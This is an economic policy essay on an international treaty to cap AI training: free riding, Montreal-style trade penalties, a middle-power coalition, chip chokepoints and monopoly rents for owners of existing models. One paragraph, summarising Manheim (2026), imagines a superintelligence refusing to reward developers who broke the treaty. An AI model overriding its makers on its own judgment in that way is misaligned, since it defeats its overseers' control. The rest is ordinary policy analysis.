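Even if the United States and China both preferred a treaty to a race, about 190 other governments would have to decide whether to join. Each has a reason to stay out, because a working treaty would make everyone safer, including people in countries that never signed, but only members would have to admit inspectors and give up better AI. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a benefit without helping to provide it.

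There is no world government to force states to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if staying in it suits its members. The economist Scott Barrett built a theory on this in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), economists first used these two tests in 1983 to study whether price-fixing cartels hold together.

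### Why voluntary treaties stay small

An experiment in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) illustrates the theory with simple numbers. Suppose each of ten countries owns one resource. A country that keeps its resource gets 5 from it. A country that contributes it to a common good gives 2 to every country, itself included. If all ten contribute, each gets 20, and if none does, each gets 5. But whatever the others do, a country gets 3 more by keeping its resource than by contributing it.

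Now suppose some countries sign a treaty and decide together whether to contribute. Three members that contribute get 6 each, slightly more than the 5 they would get otherwise. If one leaves, the other two would get only 4 each by contributing, so they stop, and the leaver gets 5 again. Each member therefore does better to stay. Four members get 8 each, but a member that leaves knows that the other three will keep contributing, because 6 is still more than 5. The leaver keeps its own 5 and gets 6 from their contributions, for a total of 11. So the treaty shrinks back to three members, even in a world of 200 countries. The outsiders get 11 each, nearly twice as much as the members.

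Other models give similar numbers. The founding papers of the 1990s typically predicted two or three members, as Grabisch and colleagues report, and a later one allowed at most four. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) found that the number depends on the problem. Cooperation can fail with only three countries or succeed with 200, but all 200 cooperate only when they have little to gain from it. In the example, if each contribution gave everyone 0.6 instead of 2, nine of the ten countries would join, but full cooperation would raise each country's payoff only from 5 to 6. Members stay because the others threaten to stop contributing if they leave, but that threat isn't credible when a lot is at stake, because the others would keep contributing anyway.

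Barrett's pessimism about high-stakes treaties applies only partly to a ban on superintelligence. His model assumes that countries are all alike and that each contribution adds a little more to the common good, whereas a single successful superintelligence project anywhere can undo everyone else's restraint. If China left, the United States would have little reason to stay, so China could not free-ride on American restraint. Portugal's departure, by contrast, would not lead anyone to restart a superintelligence programme. The likely free riders are therefore states too small to bring the treaty down but large enough to host a laboratory or sell AI services.

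Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further and doubt that informed governments would want to free ride. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a state gains nothing by building a machine that kills its own people. They admit that a reckless leader might try if he saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the evidence rules out odds that good. Yet 5% is about the median estimate of extinction in surveys of AI researchers. A government that consulted experts could therefore arrive at those odds, so a treaty probably has to work even for governments that are only partly convinced of the danger.

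Barrett also found that a treaty that can deter members from leaving needs no further measures to deter them from cheating. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so the same punishment deters both. This works only if the other members notice the cheating, and a state with a secret AI project would get the benefits of both membership and staying out.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

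Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, so governments that joined had to give up something useful. Barrett argues that the treaty succeeded because it changed what a country could gain by staying out.

UNEP's *Article 4* required each member of the Montreal Protocol to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to ban imports of products containing them. Each new member shrank the market for refrigerator makers in non-member countries. Once membership reaches a tipping point, staying out costs a country more than giving up CFCs, so the remaining countries do better by joining. But no country wants to be among the first few members, so the treaty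 took effect only once its members represented two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals.

*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett 1997) showed in a model that this combination of a credible trade threat and a minimum number of members can bring every country in without anyone having to restrict trade. Much the same happened with the Montreal Protocol, whose members never had to impose the restrictions, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008). *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) developed a statistical method to infer from ratification dates whether one country's membership speeds up or delays the next. Barrett and Dannenberg credit Wagner with showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other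 countries to ratify.

Outsiders believed the Montreal Protocol's threat of an import ban because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without the ban, CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Likewise, if members of an AI treaty stop training better models but let their companies buy them from abroad, the AI industry and its dangers will move abroad. Montreal also suggests a limit to such bans. Its drafters intended to restrict goods made with CFCs even if they contained none, but gave up when experts called this impracticable. Similarly, a customs officer or regulator can block a foreign chatbot but can hardly tell whether a forbidden AI helped to design an imported drug.

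The treaty had other advantages that would be hard to copy. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs. Substitutes for CFCs were also fairly cheap, and Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to produce them, but no company has a substitute for superintelligence to sell.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, had no comparable penalty for staying out. To take effect, it needed 55 countries with 55% of the industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, the largest emitter, had 36%, so the treaty could take effect without it. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, warned that the other countries would then gain less from their own cuts. The United States did stay out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above its target. The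 planned penalty for missing a target was a deeper cut in the next period, but a country could insist on a more generous limit before agreeing to that period.

Trade penalties could have helped Kyoto, but they would not work for every treaty. Barrett observes that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe, and that blunt ones can start a trade war. In his model with Dannenberg, a tariff may be enough to make every country join if its targets cannot retaliate. If the targets can retaliate, the best possible case has two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does. Countries do better if they all join, but staying out is safer for a country that is unsure whether the others will join.

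The two economists then had groups of people play the game. When any one player could link trade to the common good, groups tried the link more often but often failed to cooperate. When the link needed as many votes as the tipping point required, groups tried it less often but succeeded more often and did better overall. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, add that when countries' needs differ a lot, threatening an embargo can be useless or even make cooperation worse. This could be a problem for an AI treaty, because its members would differ a great deal.

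### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to found their treaty. Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti (2025) ask what other countries could do if the two superpowers refuse. Their answer is meant for middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot compete with the United States or China at the frontier of AI. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the same four writers argue that no middle power can win the race or make a superpower stop on its own. Most would end up backing one superpower and hoping that it respected them afterwards. Acting together might give them another choice, and the proposal has five steps:

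1. Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only when the members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, signing costs little and provokes nobody, and it lets governments see who else is willing.
2. Members then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, as well as imports of AI services from them. They also accept inspections of the kind MIRI drafted.
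3. The agreement lists dangerous kinds of AI research and attaches a penalty to each. As an outsider goes further, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence.
4. Every member applies each penalty at the same moment. Outsiders know in advance what will trigger it, and a superpower that wants to retaliate has to take on the whole coalition.
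5. As the coalition grows, staying out costs more. Eventually each superpower sees that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would be alone. They stop racing and join.

The starting condition is quite easy to meet on paper, since on recent figures the European Union and India would just about satisfy it by themselves. The population requirement prevents a small group of rich countries from starting the agreement on their own, which may help its legitimacy.

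But GDP is an odd measure to use. The Montreal Protocol used consumption of the chemicals it regulated. The equivalent here would be a share of the world's AI chips, and a coalition would need the United States to reach two-thirds of those. Amadori and colleagues cannot require that, so they rely on the size of the members' markets. Like Kyoto, their agreement could take effect without the countries that matter most, but it would at least give its members a way to put pressure on those countries.

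*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists trade among the incentives that researchers have suggested. It compares this incentive with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market. According to research it cites, treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

### When joining is worth it

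A simple model illustrates how large the coalition would have to be before outsiders wanted to join. Let x be the coalition's share of world GDP, L what a country would lose if the whole world excluded it, and G what it gives up in AI by joining, with L and G as shares of its own GDP. If the loss from exclusion is proportional to x, a country joins when Lx > G, so the tipping point is x = G/L. The treaty's safety benefits do not appear in the condition because outsiders enjoy them too. L is set at 5% for every country, which is probably too low for a small trading nation and may be too high for the United States.

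| AI gain forgone (G) | Tipping point when L = 5% | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 20% of world GDP | About the size at which the agreement takes effect |
| 3% of GDP | 60% | More than all countries except the United States and China |
| 6% of GDP | None | Even exclusion by the whole world costs only 5% |

The United States and China together produce about 43% of world GDP at market exchange rates, and everyone else produces 57%. If every other country joined, each superpower would lose 57% of 5%, or about 2.9% of its GDP, by staying out. So the coalition can get the first superpower to join only if G is below 2.9%.

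Amadori and colleagues argue that timing is critical. An early coalition might succeed with diplomacy and trade alone, they say, whereas superpowers that believe superintelligence is close might accept huge temporary losses for a chance at total victory. The illustration supports their argument. If G is 1% today and doubles every year, the rest of the world can no longer sway the first superpower after about 18 months, and no amount of exclusion is enough after 28 months.

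L may be falling. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their home economies. If L drops to 3%, the coalition needs a third of the world economy when G is 1%, and two-thirds when G is 2%.

G also depends on what a government believes. A government that sees a one in ten chance that AI will raise its GDP by 60% expects a gain of 6%, and exclusion will not change its decision, even if superintelligence is in fact far away. But a government that comes to fear superintelligence will count less of that gain, or none of it. Fear might grow as AI improves, which would be an argument for waiting.

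Waiting for a clear warning seems unwise, though. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe without knowing how much was enough. Together with earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, they suggest that people act together only once they know the danger point to within some margin between 10% and 30%. Even then, the groups did not reliably contribute enough to be safe. Nobody knows nearly that precisely how much training compute is dangerous.

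The simple condition also overstates the coalition's strength, because it leaves out the harm an embargo does to the coalition's own members. A coalition with 20% of world GDP that stopped all trade with outsiders would lose its trade with the other 80%. A member would then lose L(1 − x) in trade plus G, while an outsider would lose Lx. Joining is the better choice only if x is greater than (1 + G/L)/2. The tipping point rises from 20% to 60% when G is 1%, and from 60% to 80% when G is 3%. Full isolation by middle powers alone would then fail even in the easiest of the three cases.

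Amadori and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting with penalties on AI products and keeping isolation for the worst cases. They also chose the 20% threshold partly so that members would not bear heavy costs while the coalition was weak. But milder penalties put less pressure on the superpowers, and harsher ones deter only if they are believable.

The last step, when the superpowers join, depends on who moves first. In the simple version without losses to members, if all the middle powers and China had joined, the United States would lose 3.7% by staying out. If the United States had joined instead, China would lose about 4.2%. So if G is between 2.9% and 3.7%, each superpower would follow the other into the treaty but neither would go first. This is the same trust problem that two rivals face without a coalition. It may be worse, because a superpower that joins early leaves its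 rival to pursue superintelligence without competition unless the coalition can stop the rival's programme.

### Pressure on the members

A coalition can also fall apart. At the tipping point, a country is indifferent between joining and staying out, so almost any outside offer would persuade it to leave. Once it leaves, x falls and membership is worth less to the others, so the next country is easier to persuade.

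The United States is well placed to make such offers. It can promise one country chips and another lower tariffs, and threaten a third with losing military protection. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates has already given up hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* recommends that middle powers build their own AI capacity partly within American-led initiatives such as Pax Silica. Governments that follow this advice would have more to lose from an American reprisal, and perhaps less desire to stop AI development.

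Applying penalties together helps against open retaliation but not against private deals. The drafters concede that their first version does not address private deals, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. Grabisch and colleagues offer some theoretical support, since in their example a penalty for leaving can produce a larger stable coalition. MIRI's draft already has something like this. A state that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and members may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. But a country that cannot easily leave will think longer before it signs, and the proposal depends on countries signing quickly.

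The drafters also reply that governments will resist temptation if they are frightened enough. It would be hard to bribe a leader who thinks that even a successful American superintelligence would end his country's independence. This seems right, but it makes the coalition depend more on conviction than on trade, and a country's convictions can change quickly with its government, as they did in Canada when one government ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the next gave up on its target.

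### Who controls the chips

Some middle powers have more direct leverage. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch their smallest features. Most of the fast memory these processors need comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea stopped supplying a superpower, they could seriously delay its AI programme.

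They could cut off chips only once, however. A superpower that lost its suppliers, or expected to, would build its own supply chain, which by Amadori and colleagues' own analysis would take a handful of years. Taiwan also depends on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to join any coalition against American AI. The best reply is that even a few years' delay would give other members time to organise and the superpowers time to reconsider. But a threat to cut off chips speeds up the investment that makes the threat useless, so a coalition should probably not make it until it is ready to act.

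The same narrow supply chain seems to give a treaty much more leverage over outsiders if the superpowers join. MIRI argues that universal membership is then unnecessary, because the United States, China and their close allies would control the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not make advanced chips, buy them or rent them remotely from data centres in member states, and the chips they already had would wear out and become obsolete.

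At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-4 took, needs about 630 H100 chips for six months. Those chips cost about $20 million in 2025. A run a hundred times as large needs some 63,000 chips, worth about $2 billion. Many governments could afford either, so the protection comes from their inability to find a seller. This should work well against the larger run, since 63,000 chips are hard to smuggle and hide. But a holdout could probably collect 630 chips, and might already own them.

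MIRI admits that countries outside the treaty would cause trouble even if they had no superintelligence project. Researchers could move to these countries and take their knowledge with them, and members could secretly place their own forbidden research there. AI companies in these countries could undercut companies in member countries, which would then lobby their governments to leave the treaty. Monitoring even harmless outsiders costs money, and this expense weighs most on small countries that join early.

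MIRI's draft treaty combines rewards and punishments. Members would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with their costs. The treaty would forbid members to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also ban AI services from non-members and pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for states that refuse to join to hire. If one of those states still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions and could eventually disable its hardware.

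*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a stranger way to deter states that get past all of this. Governments and companies would publicly agree that nobody who breaks a treaty to build superintelligence should profit from it, and the agreement would end up in the data that developers use for training. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human ideas of fairness might then refuse to reward makers who had broken the treaty. This costs almost nothing, but it would not deter a government that expects its AI to obey orders. Manheim thinks that such an AI would be a disaster for its makers too, but a government willing to break the treaty presumably disagrees.

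By MIRI's argument, then, a treaty needs only a few countries to join. The coalition can deny chips to a country like Brazil if it stays out, but without the United States it loses Nvidia and the huge number of chips already in American data centres. China is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain. MIRI describes its progress as slow, but each year of progress adds to the number of chips that a coalition without China could not control.

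## What a cap on training does to competition and profits

A treaty that both superpowers joined would affect nearly every company that makes, hosts or sells AI, but it would not hurt all of them. Some would lose their main business. Others would keep selling a product that no newcomer could lawfully reproduce, and would no longer have to pay to develop its successor. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the best text for working out which companies belong to each group, because it has separate articles on training, on chips and on how owners may use their chips.

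### What each kind of company loses and keeps

The cap stops frontier developers from training their next model, but they can keep running large models that they trained above the cap before the treaty. No article expressly grants a right to run these models, so developers can do so only because no article bans their use.

Owners may also train an existing model further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. At the speeds the draft assumes, 63 H100 chips would take about 18 days to reach that limit. This much training might teach a model recent facts or adapt it to a law firm's work, but it is very little compared with the compute used to train a frontier model. The limit applies to each run, and the articles do not specify whether several runs on the same model count together. If they do not, an owner could keep improving its model through repeated runs. A newcomer could do this only with a model that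 somebody else had published.

The right to run a model is also weaker than ordinary ownership. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off. The technical body may slow the links between chips or limit how fast they calculate, and the coalition could stop companies from selling AI services to countries that refuse to join. A company would earn money from an existing large model only as long as the US and Chinese governments both allowed it.

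Chip makers would keep a large market, because running models for customers also takes chips, and an AI chip lasts only a few years. If the technical body prohibited research into better designs, Nvidia could no longer persuade customers to replace working chips with faster ones, but its rivals could not overtake it with a better chip either. The council of founding states may also limit world chip output to the replacement of old chips plus a modest expansion. If demand for AI services kept growing under such a limit, chips would become scarce, and Nvidia could charge more without improving its designs. The draft also protects existing chip factories from competition, because selling chipmaking machines from one member state to another requires the consent of the whole council. A country that wanted its own rival to TSMC would therefore need the consent of both superpowers.

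Cloud companies would lose the customers who rent thousands of chips to train large models, but they would gain new tenants under the law, since Scher and colleagues want clusters of under 1,000 chips gathered into a manageable number of facilities. A large cloud company, unlike a small data centre, can spread the cost of inspectors and tamper-proof cameras over many tenants. It would also face delays, because moving any AI chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval.

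Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that result from training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the many whose weights are already public. Those models would remain free, but their developers could not follow them with anything trained on as much compute. This would greatly limit what DeepSeek, which is known for giving away strong models, could release.

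Many other firms build products on a model they rent, such as a program that drafts contracts. They would keep their supplier and could still switch to another. They would miss out on improvements they may have promised their investors, but they would no longer have to fear that the supplier's next model would do the whole job by itself. Much of the industry's talent would probably move into such applications, where research stays legal.

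### Owning a model that nobody may reproduce

Few firms can compete at the frontier even without a treaty. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) attributes this partly to the industry's costs. Training a leading model takes tens of millions of dollars in computing alone, but serving one more customer costs fairly little. Industries with such costs tend to end up with a handful of firms. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain, France and Portugal have warned that a few companies' control of data or cloud computing could become impossible to challenge. Marty and Warin also report the opposite view, that open data, better algorithms and small models trained on the right material let newcomers compete. They think DeepSeek's efficient models narrowed the gap but did not remove the advantage of scale.

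A training cap makes the very expensive runs above it illegal and nearly removes this cost barrier for runs below it. A set of 63 H100 chips, worth about $2 million in 2025, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six months.

The cap would also end most of the spending companies do on their next models to avoid falling behind. No company can safely stop this spending alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

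A calculation shows what happens when a treaty both removes the race cost and keeps new firms out. It uses Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition among a few firms, in which each firm chooses how much to sell, knowing that a larger total lowers the price they all receive. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the AI market.

Suppose customers buy Q units of AI service at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to deliver, mostly for computing, and each firm also pays a race cost of 500 a year. With n firms in the market:

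- each firm sells 80/(n + 1) units
- the price is 20 + 80/(n + 1)
- each firm earns (80/(n + 1))² before the race cost

Two firms charge 46.7 and earn 711 each, or 211 after the race cost of 500. A third firm would reduce earnings to 400 each, less than the race cost, so it stays out.

Now suppose a treaty bans new training above the cap, and smaller models are no substitute. Each of the two firms saves 500 a year, and no new firm can enter the market. They still charge 46.7, because a cost that does not vary with sales does not affect the most profitable price. Each firm's profit rises from 211 to 711, while customers pay the same price for a product that has almost stopped improving. Economists call the extra profit a rent, because the firms earn it only while rivals cannot enter.

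A firm might still prefer the race if it expected to win outright. A lone supplier would charge 60 and earn 1,100 after the cost of the race. If the loser gets nothing, a firm would need to believe it had about a 65% chance of winning to prefer the race to a safe 711. Two rivals can't both have a 65% chance, but both may believe they do. A firm would need less confidence if the winner got a superintelligence worth far more than today's market.

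Customers do much better if models below the cap are close substitutes for the existing ones. Suppose anyone can train and maintain such a model for 50 a year. The market then has room for ten firms (the two existing owners and eight entrants), and the price falls to 27.3. The owners still pay nothing for the race, but they earn only 53 each.

Most permitted models would not be such good substitutes. One can treat the difference as an extra cost per unit, either the additional computing a small model needs to reach the same answer or the discount its customers demand.

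| Extra cost per unit for a permitted model | Entrants | Price | Yearly profit of each existing owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 27.3 | 53 |
| 5 | 6 | 32.2 | 149 |
| 10 | 4 | 37.1 | 294 |
| 15 | 1 | 43.8 | 564 |
| 20 | 0 | 46.7 | 711 |

A fairly modest cost disadvantage is enough to protect the rent. Once a permitted model costs twice as much per useful unit, nobody enters the market, and the owners earn as much as they would if small models did not exist.

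Profits and the price also depend on how many companies own large models. If four companies held comparable models on the day the treaty took effect, each would earn 256 and the price would be 36. The cost of computing affects the price too. Chips that no longer train models can serve customers instead, and if that cut the cost of a unit from 20 to 10, even two protected firms would lower their price to 40. A tight limit on chip production would raise the price.

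The example leaves out that prices tend to fall in a race as new models arrive. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), discounts and the price cuts that came with new model versions took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is about 3.5% of a quarter's sales. Without new versions, customers would lose one of the usual occasions for price cuts.

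### How well permitted models can replace existing ones

The size of the rent therefore depends on how far a model trained below the cap lags behind the best existing models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained on ten times the cap is about two years ahead of anything a newcomer is allowed to train with the same methods. The lead is about four years at a hundred times the cap and about six years at a thousand times.

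Leahy and Alfour cite another estimate that supports this in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a position paper for ControlAI. According to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, may have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73. The cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, partly because chips have become better and cheaper.

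By these trends, a newcomer at the end of 2026 could probably train a model within the cap that matches GPT-4 and comes close to gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Such a model would be good enough for much routine work, such as summarising documents or answering customers' questions, but a poor replacement for the best models of late 2026.

A newcomer could make up some of the difference by letting a small model reason for longer before it answers, since the cap does not count computing at the time of use. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected this kind of reasoning to bring many more companies near the frontier, because he thought the gains from larger training runs were dwindling. The frontier has moved a long way since then, so his forecast looks dated. But he is still right that rules based on training compute fit badly if small models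 can compete, because such rules assume that a few big companies do all the important work. Longer reasoning also costs money with every answer, so it would put the newcomer somewhere in the middle of the table.

Open-weight models are probably a stronger check on the rent. A newcomer can download an existing large model and sell access to it without training its own. Suppose a customer values a task at $10 if the best closed model does it and at $7 if the best open-weight model does, and each model costs $2 per task to run. Many companies can host the open-weight model, so competition pushes its price towards $2. The owner of the closed model then cannot charge more than $5, because above that price the customer is better off with the open-weight model. If the two models were equally good, the rent would disappear, however strictly the treaty blocked new training.

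The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists open-weight models among the areas in which AI advanced most between July and November. Without a cap on training, a six-month lead is worth about six months of sales. Under a cap, the lead could last as long as the treaty, unless rivals narrow it through progress made despite the ban on research. Even a small lead when the treaty takes effect could therefore be worth a lot of money.

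The market would probably split. For routine tasks, open-weight models and new models below the cap would keep prices near the cost of computing. For the hardest tasks, such as long programming projects and computer security, the few owners of the most capable models would face little competition. Nobody has measured how much of the industry's revenue comes from each kind of task, so the total rent is hard to estimate.

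### How much money depends on further progress

A cap on training would put Anthropic's business at risk. Nolan reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. If a third of those expenses went on developing new models, a figure chosen only for illustration, ending that work would turn the loss into a profit of about $5 billion a quarter.

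But the company could not end the spending at once, because it has signed contracts. These commit it to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, its revenue for a whole year would be $68 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

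These contracts are the main reason to doubt that a cap would make Anthropic's owners rich straight away. In the Cournot example, a firm that has to keep paying its old race cost of 500 still earns only 211. Anthropic could use the computing it has paid for to run existing models, if customers wanted that much of it. It could also give up the chips it rents at short notice, which Nolan says cost significantly more than those in its multi-year deals. With $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, it could meet the first year's payments. But it agreed to the later payments on the assumption that it would be much larger than a cap would allow.

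Investors have made the same assumption. They valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Suppose a cap stopped its growth but raised its profit to 40% of revenue, or $27 billion a year. If investors then valued the company at 20 times its profit, it would be worth about $540 billion, roughly 70% less than on its first day. A cap could therefore make a frontier developer far more profitable this year and still leave many of its shareholders with large losses.

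Nvidia could lose even more current revenue. It sold $115.8 billion of products in its latest quarter, about 93% of them for data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If a cap removed a third of the data-centre sales, Nvidia would lose about $36 billion a quarter, more than twice Anthropic's revenue.

A fall in share prices does not in itself reduce output. If Anthropic's shares fell by 70% on the day governments signed the treaty, its models could still answer just as many questions the next morning. Shareholders would be poorer because they had paid for the profits of models that nobody would now build. Output falls when builders abandon half-finished data centres and chip factories cut production. The world would also lose whatever the unbuilt models would have produced, though this loss would not appear on any balance sheet.

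Borrowing can turn a fall in asset prices into a loss of output. A company funded by shares can survive a fall in their value, but one that has borrowed must pay its lenders or default, and lenders who lose money lend less to everyone else. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

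The Bank of England calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when suppliers invest in their own customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' products, so trouble at one company quickly spreads to another. The Bank thinks these links make stress in one market more likely to spread to others. It also warns that governments have less room to respond to a shock because their debts keep growing. But the financial system has so far coped with repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. AI investment has supported world growth, and the Bank says it may also be pushing up interest rates. A cap would therefore remove a source of growth but might make borrowing cheaper for everyone else.

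Even without a treaty, the same bonds would be in danger if AI companies earned less than they expect, but a treaty could affect every company on the same day. Governments could reduce the shock by announcing the cap well in advance. Leahy and Alfour's proposal would have a similar effect, because the terms of their agreements would start only once enough countries had joined, and investors could follow how many had signed. They also oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, partly because computing power and existing AI systems have so much scientific, economic and military value. Under rules like these, most of the buildings and chips would stay in use, though perhaps at lower rents than their owners had expected.

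But a long warning would probably start a rush. Under the MIRI draft, a model counts as existing if its owner created it before the agreement entered into force, so every developer would want to finish its largest possible model before that date. In the Cournot example, a third firm stays out of an endless race because it would lose 100 a year. If it expected a treaty in one year, it would accept that loss once and then earn 400 a year under the cap. With three firms, the price afterwards would be 40 instead of 46.7, so the rush would benefit customers. It would also cause the hurried development that the treaty is meant to prevent. An earlier cut-off date, announced without warning, would avoid the rush but leave the rent to fewer firms.

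Governments might have to pay for some of the losses. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could gather chips into monitored sites by using its power to take private property for public purposes, and the Constitution requires compensation when it does so. They do not suggest compensating companies for the profits they had hoped to make from their next models, though shareholders would presumably ask for that too.

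### Markets under licences, a joint project or a full ban

Under a licensing treaty, licensed companies would continue to race. Customers would keep getting improvements, and an existing large model would earn a rent only until someone released a better one. However, the cost of a licence could reduce competition. Suppose that audits and safety tests add 250 a year to each firm's race cost of 500. In the Cournot example, two firms would then lose 39 a year each, so one would give up. The survivor would raise the price from 46.7 to 60 and earn 850. Strict licensing could thus leave customers with fewer suppliers and higher prices than a cap would. The effect would be weaker if the rules also made the race slower and cheaper, because the number of firms that can survive depends on the two costs combined.

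Under a cap, a government could charge each owner of an existing large model any fixed yearly fee below 711 without driving it out of the market or changing the price, because the owners have already paid for their models and nobody can replace them. The public would then receive most of the rent. If the fee rose with sales, however, the companies would treat it as a running cost and pass part of it on to customers.

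A joint project would replace competition at the frontier with a single supplier that several states own. If those states wanted to maximize profit, the project would charge 60 and make 1,100 a year after paying the race cost once. If they asked it only to cover its costs, it could charge 26.8, slightly less than the ten competing firms in the earlier example. Either way there is one supplier, so the price depends entirely on what the member states tell it to do. Private companies might still compete by hosting the project's models or adapting them to particular trades, but their own large models would lose value as soon as the project offered something better.

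Miotti's 2023 draft also bans the use of existing models above the cap, so no company would have a protected asset, and every developer would start again below the same limit. Competition might be strong and prices low, as in the example with ten firms, but customers would lose the models they now rely on, and the industry would lose some of the revenue that pays its debts. This is much riskier for lenders than the MIRI draft, which would let AI companies keep selling the models they already have.

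## How companies could shape the treaty, and when a joint pause is a cartel

A cap on training would give the owners of existing large models a protected market, so small changes in the rules could be worth a lot of money to them. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, where rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern, and much of it could happen after governments had signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that details such as the compute thresholds might stay out of the agreement itself. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Technical officials would then choose the thresholds that determine which companies may compete, in meetings followed by every AI company but few voters.

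### How a company can profit from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it mostly works for their benefit. A few firms each have a lot at stake in a rule, while its costs fall on many people who each lose a little. In the Cournot example, each of two protected owners earns 711 a year if a permitted small model costs 20 more per unit to run, but 294 if a looser cap reduces that disadvantage to 10. An owner would therefore pay up to 417 a year to keep the cap tight. Customers together lose about 550 a year from the tight cap, but if there are ten thousand of them, each loses less than 0.06, which is too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

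Stigler's theory applies most directly to the level of the cap and to the staff of the treaty's technical body. Few people outside the frontier developers know how to train a frontier model, so the body would probably hire from those companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has observed that AI incumbents often write the rules that govern them, because lawmakers who lack expertise ask the firms for it.

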